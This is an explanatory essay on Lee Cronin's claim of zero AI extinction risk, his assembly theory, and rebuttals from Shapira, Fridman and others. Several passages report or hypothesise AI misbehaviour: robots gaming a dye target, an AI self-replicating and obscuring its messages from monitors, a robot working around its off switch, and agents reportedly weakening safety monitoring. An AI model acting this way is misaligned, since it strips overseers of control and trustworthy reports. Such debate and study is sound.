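# Lee Cronin's rejection of AI extinction risk and his criticism of "doomers"

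## Who Lee Cronin is and what he has said about AI risk since 2022

Lee Cronin is a British chemist who holds the Regius Chair of Chemistry at the University of Glasgow. He studies how life might begin from non-living matter, and he invented assembly theory, a way of measuring how much history went into making an object. He has also become an outspoken critic of the idea that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, and he puts the chance of that at zero. Many prominent AI researchers disagree, and in May 2023 hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

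Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, though Cronin complains that the term has no agreed meaning. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all such work. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who debate this risk often share their "P(doom)", the probability they give to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A "doomer" is someone whose estimate is substantial. The word is often used dismissively, including by Cronin.

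Cronin's work is making molecules and getting machines to make them. To study the origin of life, he wants to start with sand and other nonliving material, add energy in cycles, and see whether anything emerges that copies itself and evolves. His group has also tried to turn chemistry into something a computer can run. Chemists' recipes are hard to repeat because they leave out a lot of know-how. Cronin reduced the making of any molecule to four operations (run the reaction, stop it and prepare the mixture, separate the products, purify them), and his group wrote a programming language for them and built a robot, the Chemputer, to carry them out. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Lee Cronin*, a March 2022 interview, he said the first three products were a sleeping drug, an anti-seizure drug and Viagra. He set up a company, Chemify, to bring the technology into wider use.

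### Assembly theory

Cronin's views on AI borrow from assembly theory, which starts with an object's assembly index. This index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build the object from its basic parts, if anything already built can be reused.

Cronin's own example is the word ABRACADABRA. Adding its eleven letters one at a time takes 10 joins, but fewer are needed if a piece can be reused. Joining A to B, then adding R and A, makes ABRA in three joins. Adding C, A and D takes three more and makes ABRACAD. The seventh join attaches another ABRA in a single step, because that piece already exists. The word's assembly index is therefore 7.

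A high index proves little by itself, because a complicated thing can turn up once by accident. Monkeys at typewriters might produce one ABRACADABRA. If the word keeps recurring through the book, something is making it. The theory therefore also counts the copy number, meaning how many identical copies of the object exist. The formula that Cronin and his colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023 combines the two:

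A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of each kind of object, nᵢ is its copy number and N is the total number of objects. The "minus one" means that an object with only one copy adds nothing to the total, because a single object could be a random one-off, as Cronin explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Lee Cronin*.

His group tested the idea on molecules by breaking them up in a mass spectrometer, which he estimates needs around 10,000 identical molecules to register a signal. Of the samples tested, only those from living things contained molecules with an index above about 15. Cronin infers that a complex object found in many copies has a causal history, a chain of earlier objects and processes without which it could not exist. Even a cup depends on a long line of people making cups. He similarly traces a program's history back to the people who wrote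 it, corrected it and typed the prompt. Other scientists dispute the theory, and Cronin says some information theorists have told him that it restates older measures of complexity.

### What he has said, 2022 to 2026

The record is based on interviews. In most of it, Cronin is thinking aloud, with jokes and digressions, so his exact wording deserves less weight than it would in a paper.

The March 2022 conversation, episode 269 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, took place before ChatGPT existed. The language systems that came up were GPT-3 and Codex, an OpenAI program that turned plain English into computer code. AI risk arose while Cronin was defending his plan to create artificial life. He compared the fear of a lethal organism escaping from his lab to the fear that Boston Dynamics, a robot maker, would build the Terminator tomorrow. He said that no AI catastrophe was coming ("We're very far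 away from that"), but that this was no reason to ignore the possibility.

Later in the same episode he said that "we will get to an AGI", but wondered whether it could ever be separate from human consciousness, given that humans are part of the causal chain that produces it. He advised people who feared an existential threat to worry about "dumb algorithms" on Twitter.

Cronin was more careful about AI in his own field. His group had built a tool, inspired by Codex, that reads a published recipe and drafts code for the Chemputer. He wanted a chemist to correct the drafts because he thought it was unsafe at that stage to let an AI turn the literature directly into working code. He also talked about encrypting the code and licensing its use to prevent people from making nerve agents or explosives with the machines.

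One story from that episode is about two chemistry robots that Cronin's group had set to play Hex, a board game, against each other. Each robot mixed dyes, and a bluer result gave it a better chance of making its chosen move. The group had made cleaning optional, and the robots stopped cleaning their pipes because dirty pipes gave blue sooner. They ended up with reactions that were not on the list. Safety researchers call this specification gaming, which means that a system scores well on the target it was given by a route its designers did not intend. A system does not have to be clever or malicious to do this.

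On episode 404 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, published on 9 December 2023, Cronin said, "AI doomers are driving me mad." He called the doom scenario "nonsensical in the extreme" and did not expect AGI "anytime soon". He said he had started calling AI "autonomous informatics" to make people grumpy, and he thought regulating it made as much sense as regulating Excel.

Cronin gave his well-known estimate of AI risk after discussing other people's. He said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, put the risk at 95%. He said the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put it at 2%, but warned that he had only seen that figure online and might have it wrong. He asked whether you would get into a lift if someone told you there was a 2% chance of dying in it. Then he gave his own estimate: "I think there's a 0% chance of AGI doom. Zero." His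 main reasons were that nobody could describe a mechanism for it and that a machine's intentions come from people. He also thought he was watching a new religion form.

Cronin's figure of zero applied only to extinction. He asked to go on the record as worried about fake data and fake users, and he agreed with Fridman that unintended consequences need thought. He also said he would be happy to accept regulation of the systems he builds, which seems to conflict with his remark about Excel. He probably accepts rules against people misusing a tool but objects to rules that, in his view, stop people from generating knowledge.

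On 30 October 2024 Cronin debated Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, a podcast whose stated mission is to make the public aware of "imminent extinction from AGI". In the episode, *Lee Cronin vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), Cronin made claims about the limits of AI and Shapira about the danger of superintelligence. They spent most of the first half hour on assembly theory, then discussed P(doom), the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and whether a rescue robot has intent in a sense that a clock does not. They finished with the limits of AI creativity and whether superintelligence is fact or fiction.

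Cronin's interview with the YouTube hosts Wes Roth and Dylan Curious followed on 5 January 2026. Its title begins "Sam Altman Is Delusional, Hinton Needs Therapy", referring to OpenAI's chief executive and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could end humanity. The hosts published the title, so it is poor evidence that Cronin himself made either insult. Neither the title nor Shapira's billing suggests that he had retreated from his 2023 position, but neither shows how confident he was.

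### How firm he has been

In 2023 Cronin claimed that AI poses no risk of extinction and that AGI is not coming soon, but he rejected the idea that AGI will never come.

Cronin said in 2022 that he believed AGI would eventually arrive, and in December 2023 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AGI was "a matter of when and what hardware". His doubts are about the hardware. He notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and he thinks chemical systems can occupy and switch between far more states than a silicon chip can. He wants to build a computer partly from a programmable gel, a project he calls Chem Machina, but he does not expect that machine to be intelligent.

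Cronin's claim that AGI is not near is looser. "Anytime soon" has no date attached, and if AGI has no agreed meaning, it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. As a rough test, he said he would be "sold" if a system produced something truly novel that he could not have predicted even with a full audit trail of its past. He made his most quoted concession, "I may be completely wrong", in this part of the conversation, just after allowing that the leaps of human thought might come from nothing more than training across many domains at once. The concession therefore applies to his view of novelty, not to his estimate of zero extinction risk. It weakens his case that AGI is far off, because the supposed lack of novelty in current systems is one of his main grounds for it.

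Cronin's position on extinction hardened. In 2022 he said that catastrophe was very far away but that people should not ignore it, which is how one talks about a small or distant risk. Twenty-one months later he described it as impossible or nearly so, and used the word "zero" twice. He had just argued that 2% is an alarming figure when your life is at stake, so he was paying attention to the difference between small numbers and none, although "zero" may have been only a conversational way of saying "too small to bother with". Later in the conversation he softened a little, accepting that some people could go on calling AI doom a worry, provided that others did not use it to push for regulation. That was a concession about what people may reasonably say in public, and he did not change his own estimate.

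Cronin's estimate of zero risk has no time limit, yet he expects AGI to arrive eventually. His view that it won't arrive soon can support a low risk over the next few years, but not zero risk for all time. For that he needs a reason why AGI would be harmless whenever it came and whatever it was made of. He has suggested two, both as hunches. In 2022 he wondered whether AGI could exist apart from human consciousness at all. In 2023 he said there was no reason to expect that anything we make will be more intelligent than we are, as opposed to more capable at particular tasks, as a chess computer is. Either suggestion would have to hold for the chemical machines he finds promising as well as the silicon ones he doubts.

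Taken as a whole, his remarks most likely mean that he sees no danger of extinction from anything resembling current AI, and that he overstated this by putting the risk at zero without qualification. He is rightly wary of such overstatement in other contexts. When discussing alien life on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, he said that whenever he declares something impossible, he wakes up the next day and decides he was wrong.

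## The argument that AI doom has no known mechanism

Cronin puts the risk at zero mainly because, in his view, nobody has explained how AGI would kill everyone. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that we can work out the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth because it has happened before and we know how gravity causes it, but that we have nothing similar for AGI. He then imagined someone who worries that a scientist will discover anti-gravity and that the atmosphere and everyone on Earth will float away. He argued that nobody can put a probability on this because nobody knows of a mechanism, and that nobody worries about it.

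In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To estimate how likely an event is, you need past cases or an understanding of how it would come about.
2. Asteroid impacts have both.
3. Extinction by AGI has neither.
4. Any figure for P(doom) is therefore as empty as a figure for anti-gravity.
5. Nobody worries about anti-gravity, so nobody should worry about AGI.

The argument's weak point is the comparison with anti-gravity. Physics gives us no reason to expect anti-gravity, and no company is close to building it. But general intelligence exists in human brains, and Cronin expects machines to have it eventually. The only step without a known mechanism is therefore the one from AGI to extinction.

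Cronin aimed his question about the lift at people who put the risk as low as 2%. He probably meant that people who quote such figures can't really believe them, though he didn't state this conclusion. The example supports the other side just as well, because someone who does believe the 2% figure has a good reason to stay out of the lift.

He also borrowed a point from Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who rejects extinction fears too. As Cronin recalled it, worrying about AGI now is like trying to regulate jet engines before anyone has invented them. Engineers made jets safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing what went wrong. Shapira, in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, argues that this wouldn't work with superintelligence because people would lose control of the process. If he is right, waiting for the first failure is a bad plan. Even if he is wrong,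 the jet engine comparison is about when to act, so it can't show that the danger is zero.

### From "unknown" to "zero"

If we have no idea how something would happen, the natural conclusion is that we don't know how likely it is. Cronin made this point about anti-gravity, but less than two minutes later he put the probability of AGI doom at zero. To reach zero, he needs another premise, something like "if nobody can describe a mechanism, there isn't one".

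Asteroids are a counterexample. Astronomers didn't identify the first one, Ceres, until 1801, but an impact was about as likely in 1700 as it is now. Another counterexample comes from Cronin's own field. Nobody knows how life began, and he hopes his experiments will reveal the mechanism, yet he says on the podcast that life is "probably emerging" on planets around other stars. He could fairly reply that life has appeared at least once, whereas AI has never wiped out a species, but he is still judging how likely something is without knowing how it works.

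Some made-up numbers show how hard it is to get to zero. Suppose there is a 10% chance that sceptics like Cronin are mistaken, and that the risk of extinction is 1% if they are. If they are right, the risk is nil. The overall risk is then:

(0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%

To bring this down to zero, Cronin would have to be certain that he is right, or certain that AGI would be harmless even if he is wrong. Even 0.1% would be a high risk for his lift. If each ride carried a 0.1% chance of death, someone who took the lift twice a day would survive about 500 days on average.

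Cronin's best defence is that both inputs are made up. If they were 1% and 0.01%, the answer would drop to one in a million. You could also do the same calculation for anti-gravity, where a 10% chance that the sceptics are wrong and a 1% risk if they are would again give 0.1%. The method doesn't measure anything, because it can give the same answer for any fear someone can put into words.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports this defence with Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. According to the essay, experts consistently overestimate the risks from their own fields, and forecasts quickly become less accurate as they reach further ahead, until they are almost useless for policy beyond about five years.

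This is a good reason to distrust a P(doom) of 2% or 95%. But Cronin's estimate of zero is also a forecast, and it has no end date. If long-range estimates are worthless, he should not give one.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists once had to judge whether something that had never happened before would kill everyone. In 1942, when a small group met at Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked what it would do to the air. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told the story in a 1991 interview transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Teller worried that the bomb's heat would make nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse, releasing enough energy to set off more collisions until the whole atmosphere had burned.

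Robert Oppenheimer, who was about to take charge of Los Alamos, thought this a "terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. While he was away, Bethe worked on the problem and found that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". Teller later had Emil Konopinski do a more careful calculation. Ignition depended on whether fusion would add more energy to the hot air than the air would lose as radiation. The loss was always greater, even when the physicists made the most pessimistic assumptions they could about how readily nitrogen reacts. Enrico Fermi took joke bets on whether the first test, in July 1945, would ignite the air, but by then Bethe was completely certain that it would not.

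Compton may have been less sure. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation in which he said he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster exceeded a certain limit. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, but Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives it as three in a million. The second is probably right, since Bethe used it when he attacked the story in 1976. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes Bethe's reply: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." It also notes that Compton never disputed Buck's account.

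Some of this supports Cronin. Teller named a particular reaction, so Bethe could check it, and he found the fear unfounded. If Teller had said only that a very powerful bomb might do something terrible to the air, Bethe would have had nothing to calculate. People who warn about AGI are closer to that position, because they have no equation that compares what an AI could do with what would stop it. Cronin mocked them by comparing them to people who have just discovered fire and fear that the planet will burn.

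No atomic bomb had exploded by 1942, but the physicists didn't treat the lack of a precedent as reassuring. They did the calculations before they called a catastrophe impossible. Even then, they ended their 1946 write-up by calling for more research, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. Cronin has no comparable calculation that rules out an AI catastrophe. Compton's limit of three in a million also shows how little risk he would accept when everyone's life was at stake. A 2% chance of doom is more than 6,000 times higher.

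### Paperclips, nanobots and viruses

Cronin complains that when you ask people how AI would kill everyone, "they just make something up". He has specific objections to three of these stories.

The first is the paperclip scenario, a thought experiment associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone tells a very capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it uses up the whole world doing so. Cronin replies that if you "do the math", there isn't enough energy or material.

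A rough calculation suggests he is right about turning the whole planet into paperclips. Making a kilogram of steel takes about 20 million joules, and the Earth contains roughly 2 × 10²⁴ kilograms of iron, most of it out of reach in the core. Even if digging took no energy and the machine captured all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the job would take about 7 million years. But the machine would starve everyone within the first few years, because it would leave no light for crops. Fridman made the related point that a paperclip machine doesn't need to be smart in every way to do enormous damage, particularly if people have put it in charge of things like the power grid.

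The second is self-replicating nanobots, which Cronin traces to Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of building machines atom by atom. Cronin says they are "not possible" because they would have no resources to build copies of themselves and could not achieve the precision required. He says Drexler wrongly applied the principles of ordinary engineering to molecules. Cronin makes molecules for a living, so his opinion carries more weight here than on most questions about AI risk.

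His next remark weakens the objection, however: "The only functioning nanomolecular technology we know is produced by evolution." A bacterium is a tiny machine that gathers its own materials and copies itself. Self-replicating molecular machinery therefore exists, though Cronin may be right about Drexler's miniature cogs. He can reasonably doubt whether an AI could design a new kind of such machinery and get it to work. This doubt matters because some accounts of doom depend on such technology. Shapira, for example, imagines an AI that improves itself until it can rewrite the galaxy "atom by atom". The earlier parts of the same story, in which AIs take over data centres, manipulate people and hire them, do not require new chemistry.

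The third is a virus that kills everyone. Cronin argues that extremely deadly viruses have already evolved, but that they wipe out a small area and then die out because they have killed the hosts they needed to spread. When Fridman asked whether someone could engineer a perfect one, Cronin said no, for the same reason.

The trade-off between killing hosts and spreading among them does make extinction by disease harder. But it describes what natural selection tends to favour over many generations, and its strength varies between diseases. It doesn't set a firm limit on how bad a single outbreak could be. Fridman also pointed out that the virus would only have to kill humans, not all life. Cronin then allowed that a bad actor could engineer "something bad", but said that "we would see it coming" and be able to respond. This is more plausible, but it relies on people noticing in time and acting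 well, so the risk isn't zero.

Refuting all three stories would not refute the general worry, because the people who hold it don't claim to know how an AI would cause extinction.

### Expecting to lose without knowing how

Fridman disagreed that there is no precedent. He said humans have used their greater intelligence to dominate other animals, and called this "a lot of samples of data". He added that we couldn't predict what a being ten times smarter than us would do. He thought we were likely to give AI more control as it becomes more useful, perhaps over weapons as well as power grids. He himself feared something milder than extinction, a mistake that causes terrible suffering for perhaps 5% of the world.

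Shapira makes a similar argument with tigers, which are faster and stronger than we are, yet we keep them in zoos. He attributes this to "outcome steering", the ability to pick a result and work backwards to the actions that will bring it about. A member of his audience objected that a naked person in a tiger's cage would fare badly. Humans beat tigers through thousands of years of cooperation, not through one clever brain. This is a fair correction, though AIs could presumably cooperate too. The precedent is also imperfect because humans have driven some species extinct but left many others alive, and because we evolved with needs that put us in competition with other animals.

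In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira uses chess to argue that we can expect an AI to win without knowing how. He can't predict which move a top chess program will make, but he can "model it as an agent that's going to win". Anyone who could predict all its moves would play as well as it does. On this view, Cronin is asking for a mechanism that a weaker player can't supply.

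Lumpenspace, his opponent, replied that by the same logic a mouse might see a human as an agent that will win at taking cheese. Shapira accepted that humans don't want the cheese. But he said a mouse that could reason a little might still predict that mice will lose land when people move in, because land is useful for almost anything people might want. The mouse could make this prediction without understanding human plans, but it would have to assume that the newcomers want things.

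Chess also gives both sides equal pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, another forum essay, points out that AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any grandmaster, was superhuman only in games that start even. By the essay's estimate, a pawn is worth about 200 points on the scale that ranks players, and AlphaZero is rated about 3,500, so a big enough handicap would cancel the program's advantage. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would also start with a handicap. How long the handicap lasted would depend on how much control people handed over, which was Fridman's worry.

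A more recent version of the case does describe a chain of events. Shapira (2026) defended it in June against challengers from the audience at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. He claimed that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that we won't align the first such systems (give them goals that reliably match ours), and that the result would be lethal even if we did. He uses "godlike" to mean as far beyond us as our civilisation would seem to someone from the year zero, and "soon" to mean roughly the next ten years, though he'd still call 2050 pretty soon. If superintelligence arrives, either the second or the third claim is enough for disaster.

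He expects alignment to fail because developers mostly judge an AI by its behaviour, as a teacher judges a student by a test. A student can get an A by spotting flaws in the test without learning the subject. Cronin saw a small version of this when his Hex-playing robots got bluer dye by not cleaning their pipes.

In Shapira's scenario, the disaster begins at a company with mostly good intentions. Its AI finds a series of actions that lets it copy itself, then builds a successor that also tries to replicate but lacks the original safeguards. He compares this to computer viruses that have spread much further than their creators intended. In his backup scenario, AIs obey their owners perfectly, but Shapira thinks that giving everyone an overpowered genie would bring chaos and terrorism, followed by AIs that improve themselves until nobody can respond.

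One challenger at LessOnline thought that future AIs would work in teams, like departments in a company, and that people could read the messages between them. Shapira agreed that such a system would be easy to inspect by default, but said that one trying to replicate would have a reason to make itself harder to read. Another challenger, Ishan, said he saw no good evidence that AI would tend towards killing humanity. Shapira answered that anyone predicting life on a lifeless Earth would have had to argue in the same way. That is a decent reply to the demand for a precedent, but does little to show that his prediction is right. An observer of that lifeless Earth could have made many other predictions with just as little evidence, and most would have been wrong.

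So there is a proposed mechanism, and Cronin's complaint that people make things up is too sweeping. The mechanism is much less definite than Teller's, though. It includes no quantities, and Shapira's estimate of a 50% chance of doom by 2050 is a judgement rather than a calculation from the steps. The biggest gap is why the AI would start to care about copying itself. Shapira says only that this happens "for whatever reason", and Cronin doesn't think a machine can care about anything.

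## The argument that machines have no intentions and produce nothing new

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman warned that we couldn't predict what a much smarter being would do. Cronin replied that people who worry about this make two "category errors", or mistakes about what kind of thing AI is. The first is to credit AI with agency. In his view, people make the decisions that computer scientists attribute to their programs. The second is to assume that anything we build will be more intelligent than we are, when it may only be more capable.

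### Where intentions come from

Cronin argued that reasoning requires intention, and that a language model's intention comes from whoever programmed it and whoever typed the prompt. Fridman asked whether you could prompt a model to have intentions by starting it and letting it talk without waiting for questions. Cronin answered that someone would still have started it, so the intention would come from outside the model.

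This is a sensible way to assign blame. If someone uses a chatbot to write a thousand fake reviews, we should stop the person. But as an account of what a machine is, the same reasoning would apply to people. Cronin's parents and teachers started him off too, and nobody concludes that his decisions belong to them. He needs something that people have and machines lack, and he proposes free will. However, he had said earlier in the conversation that "we don't even know what that is", and if so, it is hard to be sure which things have it.

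He gave a fuller account in the January 2026 interview. According to a write-up by the technology site Geeky Gadgets, he described a sequence from evolution to sensing, memory, consciousness, imagination and free will. The write-up is second-hand, but it fits what he said in 2023, when he described how life began, cells formed bodies, and the bodies started to move and sense things. He said an animal that can see something coming, remember the past and imagine the future can then do "something amazing". On this account, living things make decisions because they had to survive, and AI has no such history.

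The sequence is plausible as a history of animals, but Cronin's argument requires it to be the only way to reach the later abilities. Chess programs plan many moves ahead without first becoming conscious, so at least one later ability doesn't depend on all the earlier ones.

### Harm without intention

The main reply to Cronin is that a machine doesn't need intentions to be dangerous. His own example of killer viruses supports this. Viruses have no intentions, yet when he explained why none had wiped out all life, he pointed to how they spread rather than to their lack of intentions.

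Shapira worries about machines that steer towards an outcome. The rescue robot and the clock from his Doom Debates episode with Cronin show the difference, whatever one thinks about intent. A clock's hands turn the same way regardless of what happens in the room, while a good rescue robot that finds rubble in its path keeps trying other routes. People built and started both machines, so Cronin can say that the intentions are theirs. But anyone who wants to predict what the robot will do has to consider what result it is heading for. Since a robot can't rescue anyone once it is off, a capable enough one might work around its off switch as it works around rubble, even without a survival instinct.

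In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Cronin could fairly point out that the causal chain began with people's instructions, though his critics could reply that nobody asked for the result. The critics' point matters more for safety, because knowing who gave an instruction doesn't help much if that person couldn't foresee what the agent would do with it.

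Cronin's argument counts against the danger shown in films, where a machine comes to hate us or wants power for its own sake, but not against the danger from a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal. He had already agreed with Fridman that unintended consequences need thought, and if AI can have such consequences, its lack of intentions can't reduce the risk to zero.

### More capable or more intelligent

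Cronin's example of the second category error is the chess computer, which beats people without being superintelligent.

Cronin thinks intelligence involves drawing on every area of knowledge at once and coming up with explanations. His example is his nephew Bill, who dislikes being called Billy. When Cronin called him Billy, the boy worked out a reply in kind and called him Leroy. Cronin contrasts this with the physicist David Deutsch's story of a chicken that a farmer feeds every day. It expects to be fed tomorrow, until one day he wrings its neck. The chicken had plenty of data but no idea why the farmer was feeding it. Cronin thinks language models are in the same position, and he calls this kind of learning "a party trick".

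The distinction is reasonable, but it gives little reason to think machines are safe. A chess computer beats you whether or not you call it intelligent. To rule out disaster, Cronin needs a limit on what machines can do, and he proposes that they can't produce anything truly new.

### Prime numbers above 1,000

Cronin said he could show "on the back of a piece of paper" why a language model can't produce anything new. He said a model trained on the prime numbers up to 1,000 wouldn't know what a prime is. It might start to guess if he cheated a bit, he said, but it would never produce anything outside its data, because it is "mining the past". He calls this interpolation, which means filling in gaps between known examples. He uses "novelty" to mean a new configuration that the past does not predict, and he thinks human minds can find it.

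He is right about some models. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, and all of them except 2 and 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. A model might learn that pattern and nothing else. The next five odd numbers would then catch it out:

| Number | Guess from the last digit | Result of dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | Prime | 7 × 11 × 13 |
| 1,003 | Prime | 17 × 59 |
| 1,005 | Not prime | 3 × 5 × 67 |
| 1,007 | Prime | 19 × 53 |
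| 1,009 | Prime | Prime |

The guesser gets two out of five. Fridman replied that a system could instead write an algorithm that tests for primes. The simplest one divides a number by every prime up to its square root. For 1,009, these are the eleven primes from 2 to 31, and none of them divides it exactly. The training data includes all eleven but not 1,009 itself. The 168 primes up to 1,000 are enough to test every number up to 1,018,080.

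Cronin said that he could deal with this on paper too, but he moved on to what reasoning is without doing so. He could have answered, correctly, that the method is ancient and that a language model has read about it. But that would show only that the model didn't invent the method, and his original claim was that a model can't produce anything outside its data.

Cronin's own lab has a counterexample to the stronger claim, that machines produce nothing new. His group trained a model on molecules with up to nine heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen), and it then generated good ones with twelve. He said these were new to his team but not truly novel, because they were "constrained by the host", the larger molecule they had to fit. By that standard, a drug that a human chemist designs to fit a protein isn't novel either. He conceded that AI can generate new things but said that how novel they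 are "remains to be seen".

Chemists have since given AI more of the work. Google DeepMind and the company Molecule.one report that they invented and confirmed a new chemical process "near-autonomously" in 31 days. According to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, most of the molecular structures the process produces have no exact match in two large catalogues.

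### The test Cronin set himself

Cronin said in 2023 that he would be "sold" by something truly novel that he couldn't predict even with a "full audit trail". Anyone judging whether later results pass this test has to guess how he would apply it. The most obvious candidate is a result about prime numbers.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the primes are spread. A smooth formula estimates how many primes are below any number, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of that number. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and the formula is off by only about 1,700. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's AI, Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude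 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four checks of the whole proof, one using a second, independently written checker, found no errors.

Few people expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had recently been predicting a proof in about 2035. When asked about a 40-day window, Claude put the chance at 0.05%.

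Those forecasts were about the date, but Cronin's test is about the content, and the best evidence on that is Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes. Alpöge, an expert who had worked closely with Claude for months, had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting. He guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem, and he says it then "began to leave me in awe". He says this happened dozens of times and gives one example. The proof needs a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge thought that this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

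Whether this passes Cronin's test depends on what he meant by predicting something from a full audit trail. If the trail includes the model's internal settings, every prompt and every random number it used, he could in principle rerun the program and get the same proof. But then no ordinary computer program could pass, even if it cured every disease, and the test would identify computers rather than measure creativity.

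If he may instead read the records but not rerun anything, the proof passes easily, but so do much simpler programs. Cronin told Fridman that you can't predict what some cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, will do, and that they are "mining novelty in the future by iteration". He had also called their complexity "pseudo", so he may not have meant much by this. But if cellular automata can produce novelty this way, he needs to explain why a language model can't.

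He might also have meant that the result mustn't be a blend of things people already knew. The Riemann proof uses published mathematics, and Rubinstein has compiled a census of the results it relies on, but human proofs rely on earlier work too. Cronin said that genuine novelty comes from bringing together things with different histories, and that the greater the difference, the more novelty they generate. Alpöge's account of joining two quite different ideas fits that description well.

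A smaller result is easier to inspect. In July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its current form from 1939. In the post, which Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces, he thanked one friend for asking about the problem and another, Anthropic's model Fable, for working on it during the World Cup final. The conjecture concerns functions that use only addition and multiplication. If such a function magnifies volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, it should always be possible to run it backwards. With u standing for 1 + xy, the counterexample turns three numbers into three others:

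(x, y, z) → (u³z + y²u(3u + 1), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The function maps both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so that output doesn't determine the input. Mathematicians had looked for something like this for decades, and anyone can check it by hand.

### What people contributed

People chose these problems. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how a staff member had told Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but in the attempt it improved a longstanding result about how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function satisfy the hypothesis. The staff member had set the goal but had not asked for this result. In November, Alpöge both chose the goal and steered much of the work.

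The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The proofs show that a quantity called the permanent can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, even though the similar-looking determinant can. Humans posed this problem too, in the 1970s.

This supports Cronin on intention but not on novelty. He can say that people supplied the goals in every case, but that doesn't mean they supplied the ideas. Alpöge says some of the most surprising ideas came from Claude.

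Cronin could still object that a proof nobody understands isn't knowledge. He said he wanted to discuss "fundamental new ideas that generate knowledge" with a superintelligence, and he thinks knowledge depends on explanation. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, similarly argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the Riemann proof "basically incomprehensible" and reports that writing it out would take about 60,000 pages.

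That is a fair complaint about the first version, but people are already fixing it. The day after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 164-page draft guide, written with help from several AI systems, and by 25 November there was a Lean version of about 76,000 lines. The objection also doesn't make AI look safer, because people like Shapira worry about machines that get correct results by methods we can't follow.

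Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that commentators at first took for a mistake. In that case, too, people had chosen the game and written its rules.

### What assembly theory adds

Cronin said on the podcast that assembly theory "shows you the way" to genuine novelty, but his view of AI doesn't follow from the theory's published definitions. The *Nature* paper defines assembly as the total amount of selection needed to produce a set of observed objects, and an object as something finite, distinguishable from others, lasting and breakable into parts. In an abstract reproduced in *Lee Cronin on Assembly Theory, Origin of Life, Alien Life Artificial Intelligence*, Cronin and his colleagues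 say the theory brings "novelty generation" into physics, but the formula doesn't depend on whether a brain or a computer generated the novelty.

The word ABRACADABRA, for example, has an assembly index of 7. If it appears twice and we count nothing else, the formula gives e⁷ × (2 − 1) / 2, or about 548, whether a poet or a language model wrote it. From a high score, Cronin can infer that some process capable of selection produced the objects. He calls this process a factory, and his examples include a living cell and a plant that makes Teslas. If a car plant can qualify as a factory in this sense, it is hard to see why a computer couldn't.

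Cronin needs further premises to get from there to a limit on AI, and the first is about time. He points out that describing a golf ball's position perfectly would take an infinitely long number, which a finite ball can't store. He concludes that the present can't fix the future completely, so new things can happen. He links this to free will, arguing that nobody could choose freely if the past settled everything.

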